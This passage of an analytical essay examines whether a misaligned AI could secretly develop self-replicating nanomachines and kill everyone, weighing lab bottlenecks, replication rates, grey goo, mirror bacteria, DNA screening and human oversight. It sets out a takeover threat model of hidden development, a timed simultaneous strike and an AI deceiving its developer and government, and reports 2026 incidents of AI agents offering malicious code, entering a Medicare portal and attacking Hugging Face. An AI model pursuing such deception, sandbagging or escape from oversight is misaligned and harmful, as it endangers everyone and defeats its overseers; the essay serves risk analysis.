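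On the other hand, laws and institutions would slow a misaligned AI less than they slow medicine. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough. An AI that did not care about safety or permission would skip that stage. *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions whether anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of the other bottlenecks. Amodei partly agrees, because he expects AI to get around many of them over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. But developing such methods would add to the time the first project takes.

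The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They divide the path from invention to effects into four stages: someone develops a method, someone turns it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only go so fast, and the last can take a very long time. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it.

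Most of this argument concerns adoption, but an AI that secretly builds a replicator does not have to wait for people to learn how to use it or for lawmakers to approve it. The argument does apply to turning a method into something that works. Slides by Narayanan give the example of self-driving cars, which took decades because AI has to learn some things by doing them. Narayanan and Kapoor are not trying to estimate how quickly a superintelligence would work, since they hold that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

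### Can more thought make up for fewer experiments?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the most detailed argument that physical bottlenecks would not prevent progress from accelerating dramatically. It concludes that AI would more likely than not bring a century of technological progress within a decade, beginning soon after AI matched human researchers. The paper accepts that experiments and equipment would slow progress, but argues that AIs could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most useful experiments, analysing the results and re-examining old data. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories and move workers into them.

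The paper models this with a formula that economists use for research. If *M* is the amount of thinking and *E* is the amount of physical labour and equipment, then the speed of progress is proportional to

(*M*⁰·⁷ *E*⁰·³)⁰·⁷⁵

The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on labour. The 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The full formula also accounts for progress getting harder as technology advances. If *E* stays fixed and *M* grows 10,000 times, research at first goes 10,000⁰·⁵²⁵, or about 126, times faster.

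This formula assumes that extra thought can always make up for a lack of equipment. A footnote in the paper uses a less generous assumption, in which AIs first do all the research tasks that can be done in parallel and then increasingly have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. The speed of progress then grows only with the logarithm of research effort, so a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times faster, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. In that case, according to the footnote, the argument for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

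One way to compare these assumptions is to apply them to the 19-year project. They describe a whole economy rather than a single machine, so the results show only how much the choice of assumption matters.

| Assumption | Speedup from 10,000 times as much thought | Length of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Thought can always make up for equipment | 126 times | 8 weeks |
| Thinkers increasingly have to wait for experiments | 8 times | 2.4 years |
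| Half of each cycle is laboratory work that nothing can shorten | 2 times | 9.6 years |

The evidence behind the 126-fold figure comes from periods when thinking and equipment grew together. Nobody has observed what happens when thinking grows 10,000-fold and equipment stays the same. The formula may be roughly right for small changes, because one well-designed experiment can replace several bad ones. It is less believable for very large changes, because a laboratory that ran no experiments would learn nothing new about its machines, however hard its staff thought.

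The paper's main conclusion is also about average progress across all technology. Forethought notes that a century of progress could happen in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science and other fields that depend on thought or simulation advanced quickly enough. Forethought could therefore be right about the average even if molecular nanotechnology advanced slowly.

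### People as hands

Kokotajlo replied to titotal that people who follow an AI's instructions need not work at the usual human pace. This argument applies to the laboratory half of the cycle, where human researchers spend much of their time waiting for a decision, a delivery or a turn on a machine. An AI could have the next instructions ready before the technician had finished the last ones, and could hire enough people to keep the laboratory open all night.

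Working in shifts could save a lot of time. Suppose the week of laboratory work consists of 40 hours at the bench. Technicians working in shifts around the clock would finish it in 40 hours, and 500 cycles would take 20,000 hours, or about 2.3 years. That fits Kokotajlo's guess of a few years at most. But shifts only speed up work that people do by hand. Cell growth and chemical reactions can take days or weeks, and they already continue overnight.

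Instructions also have to be usable by whoever carries them out. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 laboratory novices attempt a series of tasks with or without help from AI models. Of the novices who had AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who didn't. If the two groups were almost equal in size, that is four people with AI and five without.

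A difference of one person does not show that AI made anyone perform worse, and with so few successes the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is also weak evidence of how much a superintelligence's best advice would help. A superintelligence could watch the work through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened, or hire experienced technicians. The trial is better evidence that the work itself is hard. About 19 in 20 participants failed, with or without AI, so an untrained helper may not be able to carry out whatever an AI describes.

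The helper in Yudkowsky's scenario has an easier job, since he only has to mix the contents of some packages. But this works only if the AI has designed a procedure that a beginner can't spoil. It might do this by choosing very robust ingredients. Otherwise it would have to run more trials to learn which mistakes people make, and those would involve more people who might talk.

### Laboratories that AI runs

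Robots can remove some of these human errors. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had directed an automated laboratory through six rounds of experiments to make protein more cheaply outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, the laboratory tested them, and the results guided the next round. After more than 36,000 mixtures, the system had cut the cost of making the protein by 40 per cent compared with the best previous result. Experienced people still handled the reagents and improved the procedures.

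This is good evidence that AI can run a very large number of experiments at once and learn from them. Each round tested about 6,000 mixtures on average. The invented project would need 27,500 tests if each of its 500 cycles tried 55 candidates. GPT-5's laboratory carried out more tests than that in only 6 rounds. The total number of experiments is therefore a poor guide to how long a development project would take, which depends mainly on how many rounds of experiments have to wait for earlier results.

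The task also suited automation unusually well. The laboratory already knew how to make protein this way, the ingredients were available, and a machine could measure how much protein each mixture produced, so GPT-5 only had to find a better recipe. A nanofactory project would begin without a working process or a standard way to measure success, and a failed test might produce only an unclear microscope image. A much more capable system could probably choose better experiments than GPT-5 did, and might need fewer rounds for the same problem, but it would still need a laboratory equipped to make and measure whatever it was trying to build.

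No comparable laboratory exists for mechanosynthesis, where researchers still work with one tool at a time. To run a thousand tests in parallel, an AI would need about a thousand microscopes, or a new instrument that could do the work of many. Such an instrument would probably be the most valuable thing to build first, but it would need its own design-build-test cycles.

### Factories and robots

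A working replicator copies itself, so producing billions of them would not require factories. The AI would still need ordinary industry to equip the laboratories that develop the first replicator and, if it is to outlast its victims, to keep its computers running.

A hundred teams with the same funding as Moriarty's would cost about $60 million a year, which a large company could easily afford. Finding or training a hundred teams who could do the work would be harder. More teams could try different methods at the same time, but each would still have to prepare a surface, test it and start again.

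Replacing human industry is a far bigger job. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots replace almost all skilled labour, and factories then build more factories without waiting for human workers. New power stations and advanced factories currently take about one to three years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in ten months. In the paper's example, automated factories could double their number in two years if they only built more factories. If three-quarters of them did this, the total would grow by a factor of 1.75 every two years, doubling about every two and a half years.

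Robots might multiply faster. The paper supposes that a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. It can work almost nonstop, so it does about as much as five workers, which is worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity, repairs and other costs, the robot would pay for itself in less than six months, and the owner could then buy another. The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that the robot is already as good as a person at the job, since the paper itself describes general-purpose robots in 2025 as about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person.

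Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent systems could do little in the physical world at first, so they would put resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months, according to Rodriguez's summary of a podcast interview with him. His example is converting car factories. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* supports part of this idea. A humanoid robot uses roughly the same kinds of parts as a car, including motors, batteries and electronics. Many machines would not need hands, because a factory could attach tools directly to robotic arms.

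Rough arithmetic also supports his case. By Forethought's estimate, a billion robots a year would be about ten times the number of cars the world makes, but a car is about ten times as heavy, so the car industry already handles about enough material each year for a billion robots. It is unclear how long converting the car factories would take. They would not need new buildings, but they would have to replace their tools, find suppliers for parts that cars do not use, and fix the problems that engineers found in the first robots.

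In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the other speaker expects a much longer wait of 10 to 20 years between a working humanoid prototype and 100 million to a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He points to Waymo, which basically has working driverless cars but needs years to build up its fleet. His forecast assumes that companies build the robots and have to earn money and get permission, and a superintelligence in control of a government could move faster. Even so, going from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes ten doublings, which would take five years at six months each.

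The AI might not need a complete economy of its own before it attacked. In an online debate, one participant argued that power grids would collapse within days if everyone died, and that an AI would need months or years of preparation to survive without people. The other imagined an AI left with only one computer chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can last 30 years and chips for decades, and the robots could collect more of both from empty houses and data centres. The AI would take a long time to make new chips, but it would be under no time pressure.

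If that is right, the AI would need far less time before the strike, because it could prepare a small group of robots and rebuild industry afterwards. The robots would have to find usable parts, repair one another and build new robots without human help. An AI that depended on this would want to test them first, and a realistic test would have to last long enough for things to break.

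## How fast could they replicate and spread?

Once one replicator worked, it could multiply without a laboratory. Growing from a starting mass *m* to a final mass *M* takes

*n* = log₂(*M* / *m*)

doublings. A bacterium weighs about a picogram (10⁻¹² grams). Going from one picogram to a million tonnes multiplies the mass by 10²⁴, which takes about 80 doublings.

| Doublings | Total mass | Time at one an hour | Time at one a day |
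|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 grams | 1.7 days | 40 days |
| 60 | 1.2 tonnes | 2.5 days | 60 days |
| 70 | 1,200 tonnes | 2.9 days | 70 days |
| 80 | 1.2 million tonnes | 3.3 days | 80 days |

For half of that time, the world contains less than about a gram of replicators, and about 99.9 per cent of the final mass appears in the last ten doublings. If nothing stopped them, machines that doubled every hour would outweigh the Earth after 132 hours. Limits on energy, raw material, heat or transport must end the growth well before then.

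### Energy from sunlight

Yudkowsky's replicators live on sunlight and air. To make diamond from carbon dioxide, a machine has to pull the carbon away from its oxygen, which takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. A layer of diamond one micrometre thick weighs 3.5 grams per square metre. The time it needs to collect the energy for a second layer is

*t* = ρ*dE* / *P*

where ρ is the density (3,500 kilograms per cubic metre), *d* the thickness, *E* the energy per kilogram and *P* the power it captures per square metre. If *P* is 20 watts, the layer needs 115,500 joules and collects them in about 5,800 seconds, or 1.6 hours.

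Twenty watts of usable solar power per square metre is a reasonable guess. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) assumed 100 to 400 watts of visible sunlight per square metre and machines that convert a tenth of it, which gives 10 to 40 watts. He also assumed that real chemistry would use about 100 megajoules per kilogram, three times the minimum, which raises the copying time from 1.6 hours to nearly five. For a round machine two micrometres across, he calculated a copying time of 3 to 15 hours.

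The hourly doubling in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is therefore optimistic for a machine of that size. To double that fast, the one-micrometre layer would have to capture 32 watts per square metre with perfect chemistry, or 97 with Freitas's figure. Thinner machines would double faster because they have less material to build per unit of surface area. But ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds, so a very small machine needs a shield. Freitas calculated that the smallest replicator able to last outdoors would be just over half a micrometre across, and about 99 per cent of its volume would be shielding.

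Plants are much slower. By Freitas's figures, land plants fix an average of 0.43 kilograms of carbon per square metre each year, so they take three days to gather the 3.5 grams in the diamond layer. They store energy at only about half a watt per square metre. Sunlight would let a replicator grow far faster than plants do. But plants are slow partly because they run short of water and nutrients, and a replicator could run short of materials too.

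### Carbon, sulphur and rain

The 3.5 grams of carbon are in about 17 cubic metres of today's air. Only about one molecule in 2,400 is carbon dioxide, so the machine has to pick those molecules out. Freitas assumed that it would capture about one in a thousand of the carbon dioxide molecules that hit it. He concluded that a machine two micrometres across would need 3.4 hours to collect its carbon, about as long as it would need to collect its energy in bright sunlight.

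This appears to be a mistake. With his numbers, his formula gives about 12 seconds. He seems to have entered a gas volume in litres where the formula needs cubic metres, which makes the result a thousand times too long. On his assumptions, energy would limit a single floating machine long before carbon did. But nobody knows what share of the molecules a real device could catch. If it were one in a million, the time would again be 3.4 hours. A dense layer on the ground would also use up the carbon dioxide in the still air above it and need wind to bring more.

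Other elements are harder to get. Freitas looked at three of Drexler's designs for machine parts and found that carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen made up 91 per cent of one, 37 per cent of another and 30 per cent of the third. Most of the rest was silicon and sulphur, which are extremely scarce in air. Even for the 91 per cent design, collecting the sulphur would take roughly ten thousand times as long as collecting the carbon. A replicator built only from air would have to avoid such elements, which Freitas thought theoretically possible but very difficult. Living things face similar shortages. For example, a lack of iron limits the growth of plankton in parts of the open ocean.

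A population grows only if it gains members faster than it loses them. In the sea, other organisms and natural death remove algae about as fast as the algae multiply. Nothing would have evolved to eat a diamondoid replicator, but rain would still wash it out of the air. Suppose this happens after a week on average, as it does to much of the fine dust in the lower atmosphere. That would hardly affect machines that double in number every hour. Machines that double once a day would take about 100 days to reach a million tonnes instead of 80, and any that needed more than about five days to double would die out.

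Solar-powered machines would also eventually shade each other. Freitas estimated that machines two micrometres across would do so once their total mass reached 1.4 billion tonnes. After that, they would add the same mass each hour instead of doubling. A million tonnes is less than a thousandth of that amount, so shade would not prevent the growth in the table.

### Grey goo

Fear of runaway replicators is much older than Yudkowsky's scenario. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the physicist Freeman Dyson was one of the first scientists to raise it, in a 1972 lecture. Drexler popularized the term "gray goo" in *Engines of Creation*, where he warned that the disaster could start with a laboratory accident. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wide audience in *Wired*. Freitas's paper came out the same spring. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*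 (2000), Finney raised several concerns about the paper but thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often relied on generalities.

Freitas was mainly interested in machines that eat living things, a scenario he called "global ecophagy". Plants and animals contain both carbon and chemical energy, so these machines would not have to depend on solar power. He put the shortest plausible copying time at about 100 seconds. At that rate, one replicator could in theory turn all the usable carbon in the biosphere into copies of itself in about two hours.

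Heat would prevent a conversion this fast. If the machines use 100 megajoules for every kilogram they process, they would burn or boil the material before they could process it. Freitas calculated that a slower conversion, which warmed the Earth by 4°C, would take about 20 months. He considered that much warming close to what climate monitoring could detect immediately, and concluded that people would have plenty of warning.

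Freitas's estimate of 20 months looks too long. He multiplied 100 megajoules per kilogram by the mass of the entire biosphere, which gives 5 × 10²³ joules for the last doubling alone. But he also calculated that burning the whole biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules, and machines that live on biomass cannot release more energy than it contains. If half the biosphere is left for the last doubling, the heat is at most 5 × 10²² joules, and the doubling would take about two months at the same 4°C of warming. The heat limit still rules out a two-hour catastrophe, but it allows a much faster one than Freitas estimated.

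Heat also matters much less in Yudkowsky's version. Most sunlight that reaches the ground turns into heat anyway, so solar-powered machines would add little, and satellites looking for hot spots might find nothing. Freitas considered this case and expected people to notice dust or dimming instead. A million tonnes of replicators, spread evenly through the atmosphere, would add only about half a per cent to the weight of dust in typical city air, so a monitor would have to distinguish them from ordinary dust, not just weigh the dust.

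Freitas thought people could detect every kind of outbreak he examined early enough to stop it, if they had prepared monitoring systems and similarly sophisticated defensive machines. Those defences might have to come from other AI systems.

### Factories that stay put

Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A tabletop nanofactory supplied with power and prepared chemicals could make the parts for another nanofactory, so output could still double repeatedly. But each factory would stay where its owner put it and stop when the chemicals ran out, so an accident could not turn it into grey goo. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler called this approach simpler and more efficient, and complained that fear of runaway machines had distracted people from serious questions such as competition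 between countries.

This is a strong argument against an accidental outbreak. A nanofactory, like a car factory, would lack most of the equipment it needs to survive outdoors. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could build a free-living replicator on purpose, but thought it would be very difficult and that there would be little reason to try. A misaligned AI might have a reason, but building the replicator would still be difficult.

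An AI that controlled ordinary nanofactories could instead make non-replicating machines in large numbers, without having to fit a whole factory into each one. But the factories would need buildings, chemicals and electricity, so people would have more to notice.

### Mirror bacteria

The closest biological comparison is a mirror bacterium, which nobody has made. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

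Some of the scientists who had hoped to make mirror bacteria joined a warning against it. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and that many predators might be unable to eat them. Immune systems might also respond weakly, because they recognise molecules partly by their handedness. The 38 authors, most of whom had started out sceptical, could not rule out a mirror bacterium that spread across many ecosystems and caused lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the ability to make one was probably at least ten years away.

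With suitable food, a mirror bacterium would grow just like its natural counterpart. If it spread, it would be because fewer of its cells died, which is the loss side of the calculation for algae and rain, rather than because it grew unusually fast. Replicators made of unfamiliar materials might have the same advantage.

The main objection is food, because many nutrients have a handedness and a mirror bacterium could not easily use the common form. In *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modelled competition between mirror and natural microbes. They found that a shortage of usable food, together with competition from established microbes, restricted mirror life under a broad range of conditions. They wrote in one version of the abstract that mirror life "faces severe limitations", and in another that it "might face" them.

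The model did not settle the argument. Six scientists, five of whom had signed the 2024 warning, published *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (2026). *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*, Developments Today's summary of a *New Scientist* article, reports that other researchers think the model may underestimate the danger. Neither side can test its view directly without making the organism. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments must act before anyone makes it, because containment may be impossible afterwards.

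The food objection would apply less to Yudkowsky's machines, since carbon dioxide and water have no handedness. Mirror bacteria therefore make it more believable that an organism or machine with few natural enemies could spread widely. They are weaker evidence for the end of his scenario. Adamala and colleagues describe bacteria that persist in the environment, where people, animals and crops are repeatedly exposed to them. This could be a catastrophe, but it would hit different places at different times.

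### Everyone at once

To strike everywhere at once, the machines would first have to spread across nearly the whole world, and replication alone would not carry them that far. Assuming an average wind speed of 10 metres a second, Freitas estimated that machines starting from one place would need about a month to spread around the world. Starting from several places would shorten this. The jet stream blows at 30 to 75 metres a second and could carry a particle halfway round the world in three to eight days. But it runs mostly from west to east within a band of latitudes, and air takes about a year to mix between the northern and southern hemispheres.

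Fast doubling makes the machines' distribution more uneven at first. If they double every hour and one arrives in a second city a day after the first, the first city has 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many. Uneven sunlight makes the differences larger, since solar machines would multiply quickly in a tropical desert and hardly at all in a polar winter. To even out the numbers, the machines would have to stop multiplying at some set density and wait for the slowest places to catch up. The timing of the strike would then depend on how quickly the machines reached those places, even if growing to a million tonnes took only 80 hours.

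During the wait, every machine would need a working timer or a way to receive a signal. A million tonnes of machines at a picogram each is 10²⁴ machines. If one in a trillion had a faulty timer, a trillion machines would attack early, and people might learn what was happening. Backup timers could greatly reduce random failures, but they would not help with a design mistake that every machine had inherited.

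A simultaneous strike needs machines that can travel, stop, wait and act together as well as replicate. Each ability adds to the design and testing that the AI must finish in advance.

The supplement's other ending, in which the machines kill people by using up the Earth's resources, needs no timer. But the machines' total mass would have to grow far beyond a million tonnes, and they would dim the sunlight or heat the ground as it grew. Even then, the warning could be short. Freitas calculated that solar machines replicating at the fastest rate he thought possible would go from dimming sunlight by 1 per cent, which instruments could already measure, to shading the whole planet in only three and a half hours.

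## Would people notice and stop it?

Once solar-powered replicators were dimming the sunlight, people might have only a few hours left. They would probably have to stop the AI earlier, while it was still designing parts, ordering materials and testing prototypes. During those stages it would depend on computers, suppliers and laboratories that people run, and any of those people might refuse to help or might alert someone who could intervene.

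### Who could see what

| Who | What they can observe | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's developer | What the system reads and writes, which tools it uses, and some of its internal workings | Switch it off, retrain it or restrict its access |
| Computing providers | Who pays, how much computing they use and how much data they send | Suspend the account or shut down the machines |
| DNA and protein suppliers | The sequence, the customer and the delivery address | Ask questions, refuse the order or report it |
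| Laboratory staff | Instructions, equipment, samples and results | Stop work, or tell a manager or the authorities |
| Security services | Messages, payments and shipments that the law lets them examine | Search, seize, arrest and freeze money |

Those listed in the table could get in the way without understanding the whole plan, but most could only delay it. If a supplier turned down an order or a technician resigned, the AI would still be running and could try again. Only the developer or a government could end the project, and the developer could do so only if it could shut down every machine running a copy of the AI.

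The developer is also best placed to notice a problem, since it can record everything the system reads and writes, but reading it all would be difficult. If an AI thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person, and a person needs as long to follow its reasoning as to do the same reasoning themselves, then checking one day's work by one copy would take a person about 27 years. Developers can use other AI systems to do most of the reading, but this helps only if those systems report what they find.

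Computing providers see less, because their customers generally expect them not to read private data, but they do know how much computing each customer uses. If the million superintelligences that Kokotajlo imagined each ran on one processor drawing a kilowatt, they would draw a gigawatt in total, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Nobody could hide a data centre that size. But its owner might have built it for AI research, and from outside, simulations of molecular tools could look much like drug research.

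Laboratory staff are closest to the physical work. An experienced chemist who received strange instructions would probably ask what they were for, whereas the helper in Yudkowsky's scenario sees only some packages and a beaker. American scientists now have more reason to speak up. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, on a policy under which the government will hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research. The policy concerns the life sciences, so it might bring the early protein stage to someone's attention, but it would not cover a team placing carbon atoms on silicon in a vacuum chamber.

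Security services have the strongest powers but usually need a reason to use them. Their record with ordinary biological threats is not encouraging. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes America's record of intercepting dangerous material as "defined more by luck than by design". Border agents can seize a suspicious sample but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Unlicensed laboratories have operated inside the country until someone found them by accident, and for years the Defense Department shipped live anthrax to laboratories in several states and abroad. These failures involved known organisms, which are much easier to identify than a new kind of machine. But a programme with a hundred microscope teams would be harder to overlook than one unlicensed laboratory.

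### DNA screening

Governments already take an interest in the mail-order step, because people could also use synthetic DNA to make a dangerous virus. A supplier that screens its orders looks for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other biological risks. If it finds one, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack calls this screening "largely an honor system", because it rests mostly on agreements among the suppliers themselves. He is an executive at one of those suppliers, which would benefit if its competitors had to pay for the same checks.

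The US government first issued guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, and suppliers could choose whether to follow it, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A framework released in April 2024 made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, says on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

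NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that under the new rules, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The screening services must also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, which will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised.

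A researcher who breaks the policy's rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to watch their staff. But the policy will not be in full force until October 2027, and it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A future president could change it, and NIST's part depends on funding from Congress.

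Congress is considering bills that would cover the whole gene synthesis market. One, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require every gene synthesis company to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The idea has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA, signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for compulsory screening. FAI, a think tank, helped to organise the letter.

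Europe is moving in the same direction. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that includes gene synthesis screening. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, describes the act as must-pass legislation, but it won't bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. The British government started by publishing voluntary guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening to other countries without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

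These measures would do more to stop an AI from ordering a known pathogen than to stop Yudkowsky's plan. Most screening systems compare an order with known pathogens and toxins, and the first parts of a molecular factory would be neither. Customer checks are more relevant, because a supplier should question an unwitting helper who has no laboratory and no plausible use for the material. The records could also help investigators who already had another reason to be suspicious. The rules cover DNA, RNA and the machines that make them, but not finished proteins. However, a company that makes proteins to order normally starts from DNA, so a check could still happen at that stage.

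### Secrecy or trust

The critic who compared a nanofactory with the F-35 fighter doubted that a project needing so much specialised equipment, raw material and skilled labour could stay secret. He added that governments could freeze the money of an AI that relied on paying people, and that an AI with its own territory could face a blockade. titotal thought that people would have a very good chance of finding and stopping such a project if they looked for it.

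The chance that people would notice and stop the project depends heavily on how long it takes. In three weeks, a few dozen people might each see one odd order or one strange result. Over several years, employees leave, auditors visit and equipment needs repair, so many more outsiders see some of the work and have more time to compare what they saw.

Kokotajlo accepts much of this, because he expects that AIs working in secret could not scale up their research as far. As an illustration, he gives them a 5 per cent chance of success for each tenfold increase in experiments. At that rate, they would have a 5 per cent chance if they were limited to ten times as many experiments, compared with 14 per cent if they could run a thousand times as many.

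Kokotajlo (2025) does not think a misaligned AI would need to hide. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he defended a fictional forecast he had co-written against criticisms from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In the forecast, a misaligned AI wins the trust of the company that built it and of the US government. Kokotajlo expected that some employees would become suspicious but would not be able to "build enough consensus" to act. He compared them to members of the public who don't want OpenAI to gain enormous unaccountable power. He argued that these people have not forced the company to reform because they cannot agree whether it is behaving badly or just differently from how they would like.

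Tom Davidson, who studies AI risks, thought that employees who feared for their lives would try harder than that. They could ask the AI for the 50 most promising ways to defend people against dangerous technology, and ask human experts to write a separate list. If the experts came up with an excellent idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it not to. Davidson doubted that a real company would go to so much trouble, and he was unsure how much it would help. The test also works only if the experts can think of an idea that the AI is withholding.

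Lukas Finnveden, another participant, objected to the comparison with the public because a company has far more control over its own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. If the whole company were suspicious of its AI, he said, it would be more like the government and most of civil society pressuring OpenAI together. Kokotajlo conceded that this would be different. He had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior employees who did not.

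The disagreement is therefore mostly about company leaders and officials, and calculations about nanotechnology can't settle it. In the earlier exchange, titotal had argued that if a whole nation worked for the AIs, somebody would tip off the outside world unless the AIs could control people's minds, and that AIs with that ability would hardly need nanotechnology. Kokotajlo's argument doesn't require mind control, because technicians who believe they are developing a medicine have no secret to give away. But titotal was right that the weapon matters less if people trust the AIs this much. An AI that a government allowed to run a national research programme without serious checks would already have much of the power that the nanomachines were supposed to give it.

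Trust would also have to extend beyond one country, because foreign governments and rival companies would have good reason to investigate a huge programme in molecular manufacturing even if the host government saw nothing wrong. Kokotajlo did not think events would go as smoothly as in his forecast. He could imagine "something more like a messy war" instead of a sudden strike, but he still thought people would be in a very bad position if the first superintelligence was deceptive and the authorities trusted it.

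### Would people recognise the danger?

Yudkowsky and Soares go further than Kokotajlo and argue that people could watch parts of the plan unfold without recognising what they were seeing. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that people cannot check the output of a system much more capable than they are by reading it and working out all its consequences. On this view, a technician could examine a vial of designed proteins for weeks without learning what the proteins would build.

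This is a strong argument about the vial, but people often stop things they do not understand. A bank can block a payment, or a supplier can refuse an order, because the customer's story makes no sense, even if neither ever learns the real purpose. The AI would have to make every stage look ordinary as well as hide its purpose, and that gets harder when the project needs expensive instruments and a large staff.

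Recognising a danger does not guarantee a quick response, either. In the same discussion as Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky complained that even after COVID-19, governments had not shut down gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new abilities and can make viruses more dangerous. His example is now somewhat out of date, because the American policy that Nextgov reported in July 2026 treats dangerous gain-of-function research as too risky to pursue. But that policy came more than six years after the pandemic began, and a misaligned AI might cause a catastrophe in less time.

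Several incidents in 2026 give some evidence about how people respond to misbehaving AI systems. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) worked on the live internet. One agent offered malicious code to a software project, and the human maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused it. So an ordinary person with the authority to refuse can be enough to stop an AI.

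We can't tell from one refusal how often other maintainers would have accepted similar code. Code reviewers also know some of the warning signs from past attacks, whereas no one has comparable experience with the first parts of a nanofactory. And a much more capable system might write code that nobody could see anything wrong with. The case is therefore evidence that people are not helpless now, but little evidence that they would recognise a superintelligence's work.

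A case in Australia went worse. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI should be best placed to monitor its own system, but it took roughly two months to find out, in August, and didn't tell the Australian government until September.

A delay like that would be disastrous in the fast version of the scenario. If the AI needed 20 test cycles of one day each, and its replicators then doubled every hour until they weighed a million tonnes, it would finish in little more than three weeks. In a project that took 9.6 years, a two-month delay would leave the authorities more than nine years to act. The Medicare case suggests that developers can be slow to notice break-ins, but it does not refute titotal's claim that people would probably discover a long project.

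It is also hard to know how typical the case is. The public hears only about incidents that someone finds, so the average delay before discovery among known cases could be much shorter than the true average. A superintelligence trying to hide would presumably be harder to catch than the agents of 2026. However, experience with hacking may make people too pessimistic about detecting a physical project, because a computer break-in may leave only records, whereas a secret laboratory has rent, deliveries and employees.

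The companies did act once they knew about serious incidents. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses had a commercial cost, and they are evidence that competition does not always stop a developer from slowing down.

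They are weaker evidence against Kokotajlo's concern, which was about leaders who see no clear sign of trouble. People already agree that breaking into another company's computers is bad. A system that behaved well while it quietly prepared something worse might never cause an incident that made its developer pause.

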